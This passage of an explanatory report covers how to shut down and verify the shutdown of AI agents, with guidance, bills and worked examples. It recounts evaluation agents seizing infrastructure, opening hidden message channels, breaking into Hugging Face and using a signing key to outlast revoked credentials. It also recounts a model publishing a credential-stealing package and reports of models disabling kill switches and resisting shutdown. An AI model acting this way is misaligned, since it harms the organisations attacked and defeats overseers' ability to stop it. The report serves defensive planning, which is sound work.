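| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of Artifactory. They take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and bring a rebuilt version online | Evaluations resume on 7 July |
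| 8 July | No response | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message channel in the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | No response from OpenAI | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 | Accounts and files that the agents created remain |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation entirely | Other work with the same family of models continues |
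| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with that family and locked the weights | One little-used version is still running |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds that version and shuts it down | |

The means of stopping the runs existed throughout. On 19 July, responders began using them less than six hours after the alert, but 22 days after the first one. In June, on-call staff had seen the messages and connected them with the evaluation. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not realise in early July how significant the communication between agents was. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

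The measures of 5 and 6 July dealt with the damage responders had found. They removed the accounts and credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. A day later, the same model returned to the same kind of task, and its agents found other routes. OpenAI notes that it had trained the model during the weeks when the first message channel was open. If the model learned during that training to look for such a channel, that tendency would have been in its weights, and rebuilding Artifactory could not have removed it.

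Earlier runs had also left a signing key in Artifactory's storage, and on 19 July agents using a different model found it. They could use the key to create new administrator credentials, so revoking the old ones would not have kept them out. Over the following hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They then rebuilt much of the affected infrastructure.

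OpenAI was slow to connect its agents with the break-in. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. By the time OpenAI stopped the runs, the intrusion had been over for six days, and only Hugging Face could revoke the stolen credentials.

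This is mainly OpenAI's own account, although the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate the key findings.

### Anthropic's evaluations, April to July 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 evaluation runs. The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

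In one incident, a model published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to Anthropic, the package was online for about one hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company. The package copied the company's credentials and sent them where the model could collect them, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

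PyPI's automatic checks removed the package independently of Anthropic's decision to halt the evaluations. Removal prevented new downloads, but the downloaded copies had already run. Even if someone had killed the model's harness immediately after publication, the package would have stayed available until PyPI removed it, and any system that downloaded it could have run it.

In another incident, the model concluded during the run that its target was real and ended the attack without outside intervention. An older model in a different incident also recognised that it had reached a real system, but continued. Anthropic points out that these were isolated cases, not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence about whether newer models can be relied on to stop themselves.

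Anthropic notified its partner on 27 July and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and on 30 July it was still trying to reach the third. Halting the evaluations had prevented further runs, but the organisations themselves still had to replace the passwords and keys that the models had obtained. The third could not begin until it knew what had happened.

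## In what order should an AI agent be shut down, and how is the result checked?

To shut down an AI agent, an operator has to stop its processes and the work it has delegated, cancel the schedules it has created, and revoke the credentials it uses. The order matters because stopping one part can start another, or destroy information the operator needs to find the rest. The operator also has to decide whether to stop the agent immediately or let it reach a safe point first.

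### Immediate and orderly stops

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Each has a rough counterpart in software:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controls cut the power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts to a standstill | A forced kill, or switching off the computer |
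| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a standstill, and then the controls cut their power | A stop request, followed by a forced kill at a deadline |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a standstill and keep their power | A pause, with the process still in memory |

Cutting power immediately is not always safest. A heavy spindle may keep turning for a minute without power, although its motor could have braked it in a few seconds. An electromagnet that loses power drops whatever it is carrying. The standard therefore allows an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risks. It does not allow category 2, which leaves the motors powered. It also requires that resetting the emergency stop does not restart the machine. A supervisor that automatically restarts a killed agent would break that rule.

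An immediate stop is better when an agent's next actions could do more harm than a half-finished task. Suppose an agent is moving a company's website to a new server. It has taken the old site offline and needs two more minutes to start the new one. If the operator stops it now, the company has no website until somebody finishes the job. But if the agent is sending customer records to a stranger, waiting two minutes lets it send more.

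An orderly stop still needs a deadline, because an agent that keeps finding one more thing to finish could delay it indefinitely.

### Saving the memory before a kill

A forced kill destroys any information held only in the harness's memory. This can include the latest part of the transcript, a script the agent ran without saving, and the task numbers needed to cancel background work at other services.

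On Linux, an operator can preserve this information by freezing the agent first:

1. The operator writes 1 to the file cgroup.freeze, which makes the kernel pause every process in the agent's cgroup. The file cgroup.events shows when they have all paused.
2. The operator copies their memory to a file on another machine. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated by software, the host can save the memory of the whole virtual machine, including its kernel.
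3. The operator force-kills the processes, which works even while they are frozen.

Freezing a process stops it from sending another payment or e-mail nearly as fast as killing it would. Copying its memory takes longer, about a minute for 64 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second.

A supervisor may interrupt this procedure. A frozen container does not respond to the kubelet's health probes, so with the default settings the kubelet kills it after about half a minute and usually starts a new one. The operator then loses the evidence and has a running agent again. To prevent this, the operator has to turn off the probes and automatic restarts before freezing the agent.

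The saved memory can be dangerous because it may contain working credentials, and anyone who can load a complete copy of a virtual machine may be able to resume the agent. The operator should restrict access to the saved memory and revoke those credentials. If an agent may have taken control of the kernel, the operator cannot rely on that kernel to freeze the agent, and should pause the virtual machine from its host or cut the power.

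Operators can limit the log data lost in an immediate kill by having the harness send logs to a separate machine while the agent runs. The kill then destroys only the entries not yet sent.

### Stopping the work around the agent

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a procedure called coordinated shutdown. Lu works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and designed it for agents under evaluation, which may find unexpected routes to their goals. It uses a shutdown controller, a program outside the agent's reach, and works roughly like this:

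1. While the agent runs, the test environment records the work it starts or delegates, its scheduled tasks, and the permissions they use.
2. When a stopping condition is met, such as activity that could affect real people or systems outside the test, the controller uses these records to find the related work.
3. The controller disables any task that would start because the agent has stopped.
4. It stops the agent, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.
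5. It disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work.
6. A separate verifier checks what is still running, pending or accessible.

The third step is necessary because another program may be monitoring a regular signal from the agent and start a task when the signal stops. For example, a company might have an agent that answers customers' e-mails and sends a signal every minute, with a standby agent that takes over after five minutes without one. If the operator kills the first agent because it is giving customers wrong refunds, the standby will soon start on the same mailbox, perhaps with the same faulty instructions. An agent could also create such a task itself, such as a script that publishes a set of files if the agent stops sending the signal.

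Freezing the agent does not avoid this problem, because a frozen agent sends no signals either. The operator has to disable the standby or the script before freezing or killing the agent. Lu adds that if the service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. An agent that controls the cooling of a data centre would need such a replacement.

Apart from these two rules, Lu does not require a particular order, but the controller should have its own credentials for cancelling work. If it relied on the agent's token and revoked that token first, the service would reject its request to cancel a sub-agent's task, and the task would continue.

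Coordinated shutdown depends on complete records that no agent can alter. If the records are incomplete, the operator may miss a task or have to stop unrelated work to be sure of stopping every task. Lu also wants shutdown to cover the agents that help run the evaluation, since they may start tasks of their own. If other programs have already acted on instructions the agent saved, the operator may have to stop those programs too.

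Lu describes the design but does not report a test of it. The design also requires tools to support cancellation, and Khan's measurements showed that many do not do so reliably. Even a complete shutdown stops only the work that the evaluator still controls.

### Revoking a credential or removing an identity

To revoke access, an operator can withdraw a credential or disable the identity behind it. An identity is an account, such as "invoice-agent", to which a service attaches permissions. One identity can have several credentials, just as an employee may have both a password and a door card, so withdrawing one credential leaves the others working.

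| Action | What it prevents | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking one access token | Use of that token, at services that check whether it is still valid | The identity's other tokens and keys |
| Revoking a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens | New access tokens from that refresh token | Access tokens that the program already has, until they expire |
| Disabling the identity | New logins and, normally, new tokens | Open sessions, keys stored at other services, and tokens that services accept without asking the issuer |
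| Deleting the identity | The same, and it removes the account's permissions | Other accounts that the agent created, and work that others have already accepted |

Some tokens carry the issuer's digital signature and an expiry time. A service can check both without contacting the issuer, which is fast but does not detect revocation. A token that lasts an hour may therefore work for up to an hour after the operator disables the account. The operator can wait for it to expire, as with a lease, or tell each service to reject it.

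During an emergency, disabling an agent's account is usually better than deleting it. Deletion can remove the list of the account's permissions and scheduled jobs, which the operator needs to find the remaining work. Complete removal of the account and its access, called de-provisioning, can wait until investigators have copied the records.

Neither action is practical if the agent uses an employee's account, because disabling that account also locks out the employee. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also advises organisations to include programming keys, authenticated sessions and permissions granted by other accounts when they estimate how much damage an agent could do.

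An operator needs this inventory before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to security incidents, recommends listing every account, key and delegated token that an AI system uses. He also suggests working out in advance what an operator can isolate without breaking a live service, and the consequences of doing nothing.

### Guidance from British and American agencies

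The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents acted without permission. Formal guidance will replace it. *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, published by Professional Security, reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" as soon as they detect an incident or someone reports one. That requires named people who are responsible for watching higher-risk agents and can intervene.

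Infosecurity Magazine reports that an emergency halt may include restricting the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Cutting the connection to the model prevents the harness from receiving further tool calls, but a script it has already started can continue. Blocking the network prevents that script from reaching outside services, but does not stop work those services have already accepted. The NCSC recommends separating the agent, its supporting systems and the inference service where possible, which allows an operator to cut one connection without shutting down everything else.

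The NCSC also advises organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to identify. A company that notices a strange login can then contact the right operator, who may be the only person able to stop the agent.

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST (standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity) published more detailed advice for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary. It uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order requires that wording, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

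The American guidance concerns "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions, such as unauthorised payments, that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator has set. If an attacker hides instructions in a document and the agent follows them, the agencies count the actions as instructed, so these are not the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction affects how an organisation classifies and reports the event, but the operator still has to stop the same processes and tasks and revoke the same credentials.

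A successful shutdown depends largely on preparation. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend writing down how to respond to particular situations and building systems that can carry out those responses automatically. Organisations should also have ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and should practise using them in drills. Automation matters because agents can act faster than people can respond, a concern participants raised at a NIST workshop in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

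The agencies also want operators to find and restrict the ways an agent could persist after a shutdown, especially channels through which it could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.

Once an incident has begun, the recommended response includes the following measures, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*:

- Preserve the weights, intermediate versions of the model, environments and logs that the investigation needs, including records of actions that a control blocked.
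- Automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents.
- Revoke the credentials that the agent accessed, which may belong to other people.
- Rebuild compromised systems and remove hidden ways back in.

Pausing similar agents is sensible because they may have the same fault or access. It also preserves their memory while investigators find out whether they were involved.

An organisation may also have to stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover failed controls and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Without a working monitor, the operator no longer knows what the agent is doing and may be unable to collect evidence of harm, even if the agent is causing it.

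Before restarting an agent, organisations should check that the shutdown mechanisms, monitors and network restrictions work. National Law Review adds that they should check, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded actions, whether the improved controls would have caught the incident.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticizes the guidance for recommending monitoring of the model, harness, host and network, but not of the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The response measures do include revoking credentials, so the gap is in detection. It still affects shutdown, because an operator who has not monitored an agent's accounts may not know which ones to disable. Participants at NIST's May workshop were also concerned that isolating one machine may not contain an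 agent with access to many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Some vendors sell what they call kill switches for AI agents, but their claims about what the switches stop are no substitute for a test on the buyer's own systems.

### Twenty payments

An invented example shows how much each step can stop. A company uses an agent to pay suppliers. The agent uses its token to put payment orders in a queue. A separate program, the worker, takes each order from the queue and uses its own credential to send it to the company's payment service, which passes it to the bank. A scheduled job runs under another account and adds two orders to the queue every hour, on the hour.

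At 12:05, an accountant notices that the agent is paying invoices nobody has approved. The agent's task consists of 20 payments:

- The bank has settled 8, so the recipients have the money.
- The bank has accepted 3 more and will carry them out in the afternoon.
- Another 5 are in the queue.
- The agent has not yet issued the last 4.

The table shows how many payments still go out over the next 24 hours, not counting the 8 that the bank has already settled. Each row adds one step to those above it. The counts are correct if the operator completes the steps at 12:05, before the worker takes another order, and nothing restarts the agent.

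| Steps taken | Accepted by the bank | In the queue | Not yet issued | From the scheduled job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 4 | 48 | 60 |
| Kill the agent | 3 | 5 | 0 | 48 | 56 |
| Revoke its token | 3 | 5 | 0 | 48 | 56 |
| Disable the schedule | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Fence the payment service | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Killing the agent prevents only 4 of the 60 payments. Revoking its token prevents no more, because neither the worker nor the scheduled job uses that token. Revocation is still useful if a supervisor restarts the agent, because a new copy with the old token could issue the last 4 payments. The operator should also disable the agent's identity so that a new copy cannot obtain another token.

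To fence the payment service, the operator configures it to refuse every order that comes from the agent's task or the scheduled job. Each order needs a label that identifies its source, because the worker may also be using its credential to pay salaries. Without labels, the operator would have to either block everyone's payments or let the 5 queued orders through.

The order of the steps matters when they take time. Suppose the operator kills the agent at 12:05, revokes the token at 12:20, disables the schedule at 12:35 and installs the fence at 12:50. Meanwhile, the worker sends one of the 5 queued payments every five minutes, starting at 12:10. It sends the last one at 12:30, 20 minutes before the fence is installed, so 8 payments go out, including the 3 that the bank has already accepted. If the operator installs the fence at 12:05, only those 3 go out.

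The fence alone would give the same total of 3, but the operator still has to take the other steps. The agent might find a way to pay that avoids the fenced service, such as a company credit card. The agent and the scheduled job would also keep adding orders to the queue. If the worker keeps refused orders to retry later, 57 could be waiting after 24 hours (the 5 already in the queue, the agent's last 4 and 48 from the scheduled job). These could go out as soon as somebody lifts the fence, so the operator has to remove them first.

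The operator can call the bank, which may still be able to stop the 3 payments it has accepted. The company has to ask the recipients of the 8 settled payments to return the money.

### Checking whether everything has stopped

After the shutdown, someone has to check what is still active. Lu assigns this check to an independent verifier, whose criteria and records neither the agent nor the shutdown software can change. The verifier does not need to be as capable as the agent, because checking whether a process is running or a network connection is open can be much easier than understanding how the agent planned its task. If the operator needs to stop the agent immediately, the verifier does its checks afterwards so that they do not delay the shutdown.

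The best evidence of what an agent did comes from the systems that carried out its actions. The TechRadar article recommends relying on those systems' logs and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. In the example, the payment service's log would show an order that the agent had left out of its transcript.

Each check needs three possible answers: stopped, not stopped and unknown. At 13:10, the verifier in the example might find the following:

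| Item | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its cgroup contains no live process, and automatic restarts are off | Stopped |
| The agent's access | Its identity is disabled, and every service that it could use refuses its credentials | Stopped |
| The scheduled job | Two new orders appeared in the queue at 13:00, so the operator must have disabled the wrong job | Not stopped |
| The 3 payments at the bank | The bank's system does not respond | Unknown |

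Each answer calls for a different response. The operator can leave the agent alone and disable the correct job. The operator needs more evidence about the payments at the bank, perhaps from a telephone call. If the verifier recorded those payments as stopped, the company might pay genuine suppliers a second time. If it recorded them as not stopped, the company might ask for a refund of money that never left its account.

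A badly written script that counts running tasks may return zero both when there are none and when it cannot connect to the machine. This makes it easy to mistake an unknown state for a stopped one, so the verifier has to record a failed check separately from a check that found no running tasks.

The verifier can combine the answers as in Zhu and Wang's protocol for establishing quiescence, and report "stopped" only if it has evidence for every item. The operator also needs the individual findings, because in the example an overall "not stopped" would not show the problem at the bank.

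A check can also miss a job that is between runs. At 12:50, the scheduled job has no running process and has added nothing to the queue for almost an hour, but it will run again at 13:00. The verifier has to look for schedules as well as running programs, and keep watching for longer than the longest interval between runs. Lu recommends checking again if someone later changes the configuration.

A check can also miss an item that nobody has listed, like the little-used model version that OpenAI overlooked in July 2026. The verifier should compare its list with independent records, such as the cloud provider's bill or the identity system's list of recently used accounts. If either shows unexplained activity, the answer should stay "unknown" until somebody finds the source.

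## What would count as shutting down an AI system?

A verifier can confirm a shutdown only if the operator has specified what was supposed to stop. "Shut down the AI" could mean stopping one answer on a screen, one agent, or every copy of a model in the world. Different people control each, and stopping one may leave the others running.

### From one request to every copy of the weights

Suppose a travel company's website has a booking assistant, an agent that uses a model from an AI developer. The developer sells access to the same model to thousands of other companies. One day the assistant starts buying tickets that nobody ordered.

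| What stops | Who can stop it | How | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | The traveller, the travel company or the developer | The harness or the inference server aborts it | The agent, which can send another request |
| One agent | The travel company | It kills the harness, closes the session and revokes the agent's credentials | Tickets already bought, delegated work, and the company's other agents |
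| The travel company's service | The travel company, or the developer by suspending the company's account | The company turns the assistant off for everyone, or the developer refuses its requests | Other companies' services. If only the developer acts, the harness also keeps running |
| One version of the model, everywhere its developer runs it | The developer, together with any cloud companies that host the model for it | They refuse all requests and stop the servers, including those for research and testing | The weights on disk, and any copies that others hold |
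| Every copy of the weights | Everyone who has a copy | They delete it | Transcripts, other models that could continue from them, and everything agents have already done |

The travel company needs only the type of shutdown in the second or third row to stop the purchases. The type in the fourth row makes sense if the fault is in the model itself, because other customers' agents may then have the same problem.

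Somebody could reload a model's weights after every server has stopped, so a developer that wants the model to stay off also has to protect the weights. OpenAI has stated that it deactivated an internal model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Deactivating a model ends its computation. Encrypting the weights prevents anyone without the key from loading them, but doesn't affect servers that already hold readable weights in memory, so the developer has to stop those too. Restricting access means fewer people can undo the other two measures. All three are reversible, since whoever holds the key can bring the model back. The developer can also apply them only to copies it knows about, and OpenAI overlooked a running version in July 2026.

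A developer could delete the weights instead, along with backups, versions saved during training and copies at cloud companies. If every copy is encrypted with the same key, destroying all copies of the key has the same effect. Deletion is the most complete shutdown, but investigators may need the weights to find out what went wrong, which is why the American agencies' guidance recommends preserving them.

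### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A government has already caused a shutdown of the kind in the fourth row, at least for customers. Perez (2026) describes the case in *The Law of Stop*. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, was available only to a small group of organisations. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

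The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but did not disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It then trained a classifier, a program that recognises certain requests, to block the bypass. The company restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

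A developer can therefore take a model away from all its customers and return it 19 days later. But it may be unable to withdraw the model from only some of them. The order covered only certain users, but Anthropic could not identify them, so everyone else lost access too.

### What legal texts would stop

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants, can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This applies to the system in use, so if an employer presses the button, its screening software has to halt, but the underlying model can continue to serve other customers.

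The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, criticises the Act for not specifying who may order a suspension, what evidence they need, and when use may resume. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

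California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training of a model and the operation of the model and its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

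The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the number H.R. 9917. A draft dated 13 July, on Lieu's website, would have the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to be able to do four things:

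- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut down the technology

The draft lists stopping inference and shutting down separately but defines neither. A developer that kills all its inference servers has clearly stopped inference, but it is unclear whether it has also shut down the technology. The department could clarify this in its rules, or in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days. The draft defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that operates autonomously by using AI, which could cover an agent's harness. But it does not mention the agent's credentials, scheduled jobs or delegated tasks, so a company might comply while those jobs and tasks continue.

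The department could issue an emergency order if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One example is unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars in economic damage. Others are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and a system hiding its actions from a monitor. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would not get direct access to developers' servers, so the company would carry out the order itself. The procedure would work like this:

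1. The department orders measures in proportion to the incident, up to a complete shutdown.
2. The company carries them out, preserves the weights and operating records, and notifies users where practicable.
3. It confirms to the department that it has complied.
4. The department checks this through an audit, an inspection or the system's operating data.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A shutdown under this bill is meant to be verifiable, and also reversible, because the company would have to keep the weights.

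The draft covers only AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than 100 million dollars. The company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or a similar interface, and must have earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that only publishes weights for download would probably not qualify. A new model might not qualify either, because of the period used for revenue, though this depends on whether "technology" means one model or a company's whole range.

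The draft also has a gap around testing. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu calling the bill urgent because advanced models were already hacking other companies. Yet the draft excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from covered incidents, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the controlled environment, since the draft defines red-teaming as testing inside one, but it would be simpler for Congress to say so in the bill.

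Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that the company controls, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, which stopped the fast procedure but did not defeat the bill. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

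On 18 September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch for advanced systems as one option, The Indian Express (2026) reports. The order does not itself require any company to be able to stop a model.

| Text | What someone must be able to stop | Who decides to stop it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A high-risk system in use | The people overseeing it | Law, with duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
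| SB 1047, California | Training, and all copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controls | Mainly the developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Inference, user access, particular accounts, and the technology as a whole | The company, or Homeland Security after a covered incident | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | An advanced model sold in the United States | The company | Fast procedure blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026; House bill introduced on 24 September |
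| Newsom's order | Nothing yet | The panel may make proposals | Issued on 18 September 2026 |

Another American proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This could stop a training run before there was a finished model to switch off. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the US standards agency, develop ways to find and control AI agents.

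On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections. Perez wrote in early October that Congress had still enacted no law on stopping AI. He examined 40 legal and policy texts on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to resume.

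Existing law may also require companies to be able to stop their agents. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its models, including the one on Hugging Face. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report the state's claim that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested such models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. They argue that harm from agents exceeding their instructions is now foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without a way to revoke its authority. If courts accepted this argument, companies might need a stopping mechanism even if none of the bills passed.

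### Pulling the plug on a distributed system

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks a kill switch could be trivially easy for a single building or data centre, because somebody could cut the power or block the internet connection. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) objects that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so turning off individual servers may not be enough. The Indian Express adds that data centres in many countries share the work and have backup systems to keep it going.

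This is a good argument against relying on a plug, but a weaker one against relying on the developer to shut a model down. A developer already has software that distributes requests among its data centres, and can use it to refuse requests for a model everywhere. Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models shows that a developer can stop serving a model to its customers. Finding every internal and experimental copy is harder, as OpenAI discovered.

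Some critics are talking about a much larger switch, one that would shut down AI systems everywhere. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, calls a universal switch nearly impossible and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Vermeer and Rebholz can both be right, because a data centre has one operator, while the world's AI systems have many.

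### When the harness switches to another model

If the developer in the travel example suspends the company's account, the harness may automatically send its transcript to another developer's model, which can then continue buying tickets. A harness is often a small program that can run on almost any computer, so somebody trying to find it may not know where to look.

The travel company can avoid this by killing the harness itself. To prepare for a harness it can't find, it can control the services the harness uses. Security specialists interviewed by IT Brew suggest limiting each agent's permissions to its task and sending its tool calls through a gateway, a program that can inspect and block them. Like the NCSC, they also recommend separate identities and short-lived credentials. If the agent's token for the airline's booking system expires after 15 minutes, the company can refuse to renew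 it. Once the token expires, the agent can no longer use it to buy tickets, whichever model it switches to.

This works only for services that check the agent's identity. If an agent has stolen an employee's password, revoking the agent's own token does not keep it out. For agents that belong to somebody else, Rebholz recommends ordinary defences such as attack detection, although he expects attacks to come faster.

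### Weights that others already have

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones and laptops and in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Even a law ordering everyone to delete a model would depend on people admitting they had it.

Supporters of a kill switch can reply that it does not need to cover every model to be useful. Lieu's office emphasises closed-weight models, which developers can still withdraw because they keep the weights to themselves. His bill would also require the department to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definition of who is covered.

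A government could instead try to control the computers. Many people who want to run a model as large as the 405-billion-weight one described earlier would have to rent GPUs. Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruptions at this level, which would let an authority tell a cloud company to stop a model whose developer no longer controls it. The power would not help much with small models that run on a laptop, or with data centres in countries that do not cooperate. Some experts have suggested building switches into the GPUs, but The Indian Express reports that this could take years, and it would not affect chips already in use.

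Closed weights can also become impossible to recall if someone steals them or an agent copies them to another computer. Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, warn that models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. The developer's kill switch would not reach such copies, so the developer has to prevent the copying.

### Services that depend on the model

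Lieu argues that manufacturing plants, subways and power grids already have kill switches, and that governments routinely order recalls of dangerous food, toys and cars. But thousands of services may depend on one model, while a recalled car leaves one family without transport. Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue and computing thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt a small company that makes such software, but the software would still fail if it relied on a large model that the government ordered a developer to shut down.

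The Kill Switch Act is meant to reduce this harm. It would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures short of a full shutdown, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. If a model was helping users write computer viruses, for example, the developer could disable its coding functions and leave the prescription software running.

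Organisations can also prepare. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends that they list the models each important process depends on and have a fallback for each process. But in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which ITPro cites, 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down even their own active agents in real time. Kiteworks sells products in this field, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

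However, an automatic fallback to another model can prevent a shutdown. The same setting that keeps the prescription software working when its model becomes unavailable would also keep the ticket-buying agent running. The operator therefore has to decide for each process whether another model may take over, and turn off the fallback for any agent meant to stop.

### Attacks on the switch

An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could use it to cause an outage. The Indian Express mentions similar fears about switches in smartphones. A forged order to shut down a model that hospitals use could endanger patients.

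The program that receives a stop command has to check who sent it and whether that person has the authority to stop the system. The sender can sign the command digitally, which lets the program confirm who sent it and detect any changes made on the way. Each command also needs a unique number, or an attacker could record a genuine command and send it again a month later. Requiring two people to approve a complete shutdown makes misuse harder, but it also slows the shutdown and may prevent it if one of them is unavailable. A company could let one person suspend an agent but require two to withdraw a model from all customers.

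The agent itself might also interfere. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Perez reviews theoretical reasons to expect such behaviour. A system can better achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. Training does not reliably remove the problem, because a system that learns from rewards and is repeatedly interrupted may learn to avoid interruptions, or even to seek them.

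Punishing disobedience more heavily does not solve this either. Suppose a system loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop command. If it expects 2,000 points for finishing its task, it scores higher by ignoring the command. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points leaves the same problem for any task worth more than that. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Designers would instead have to rank the stop command above every other goal, and even this works only if the surrounding systems can handle the stop safely.

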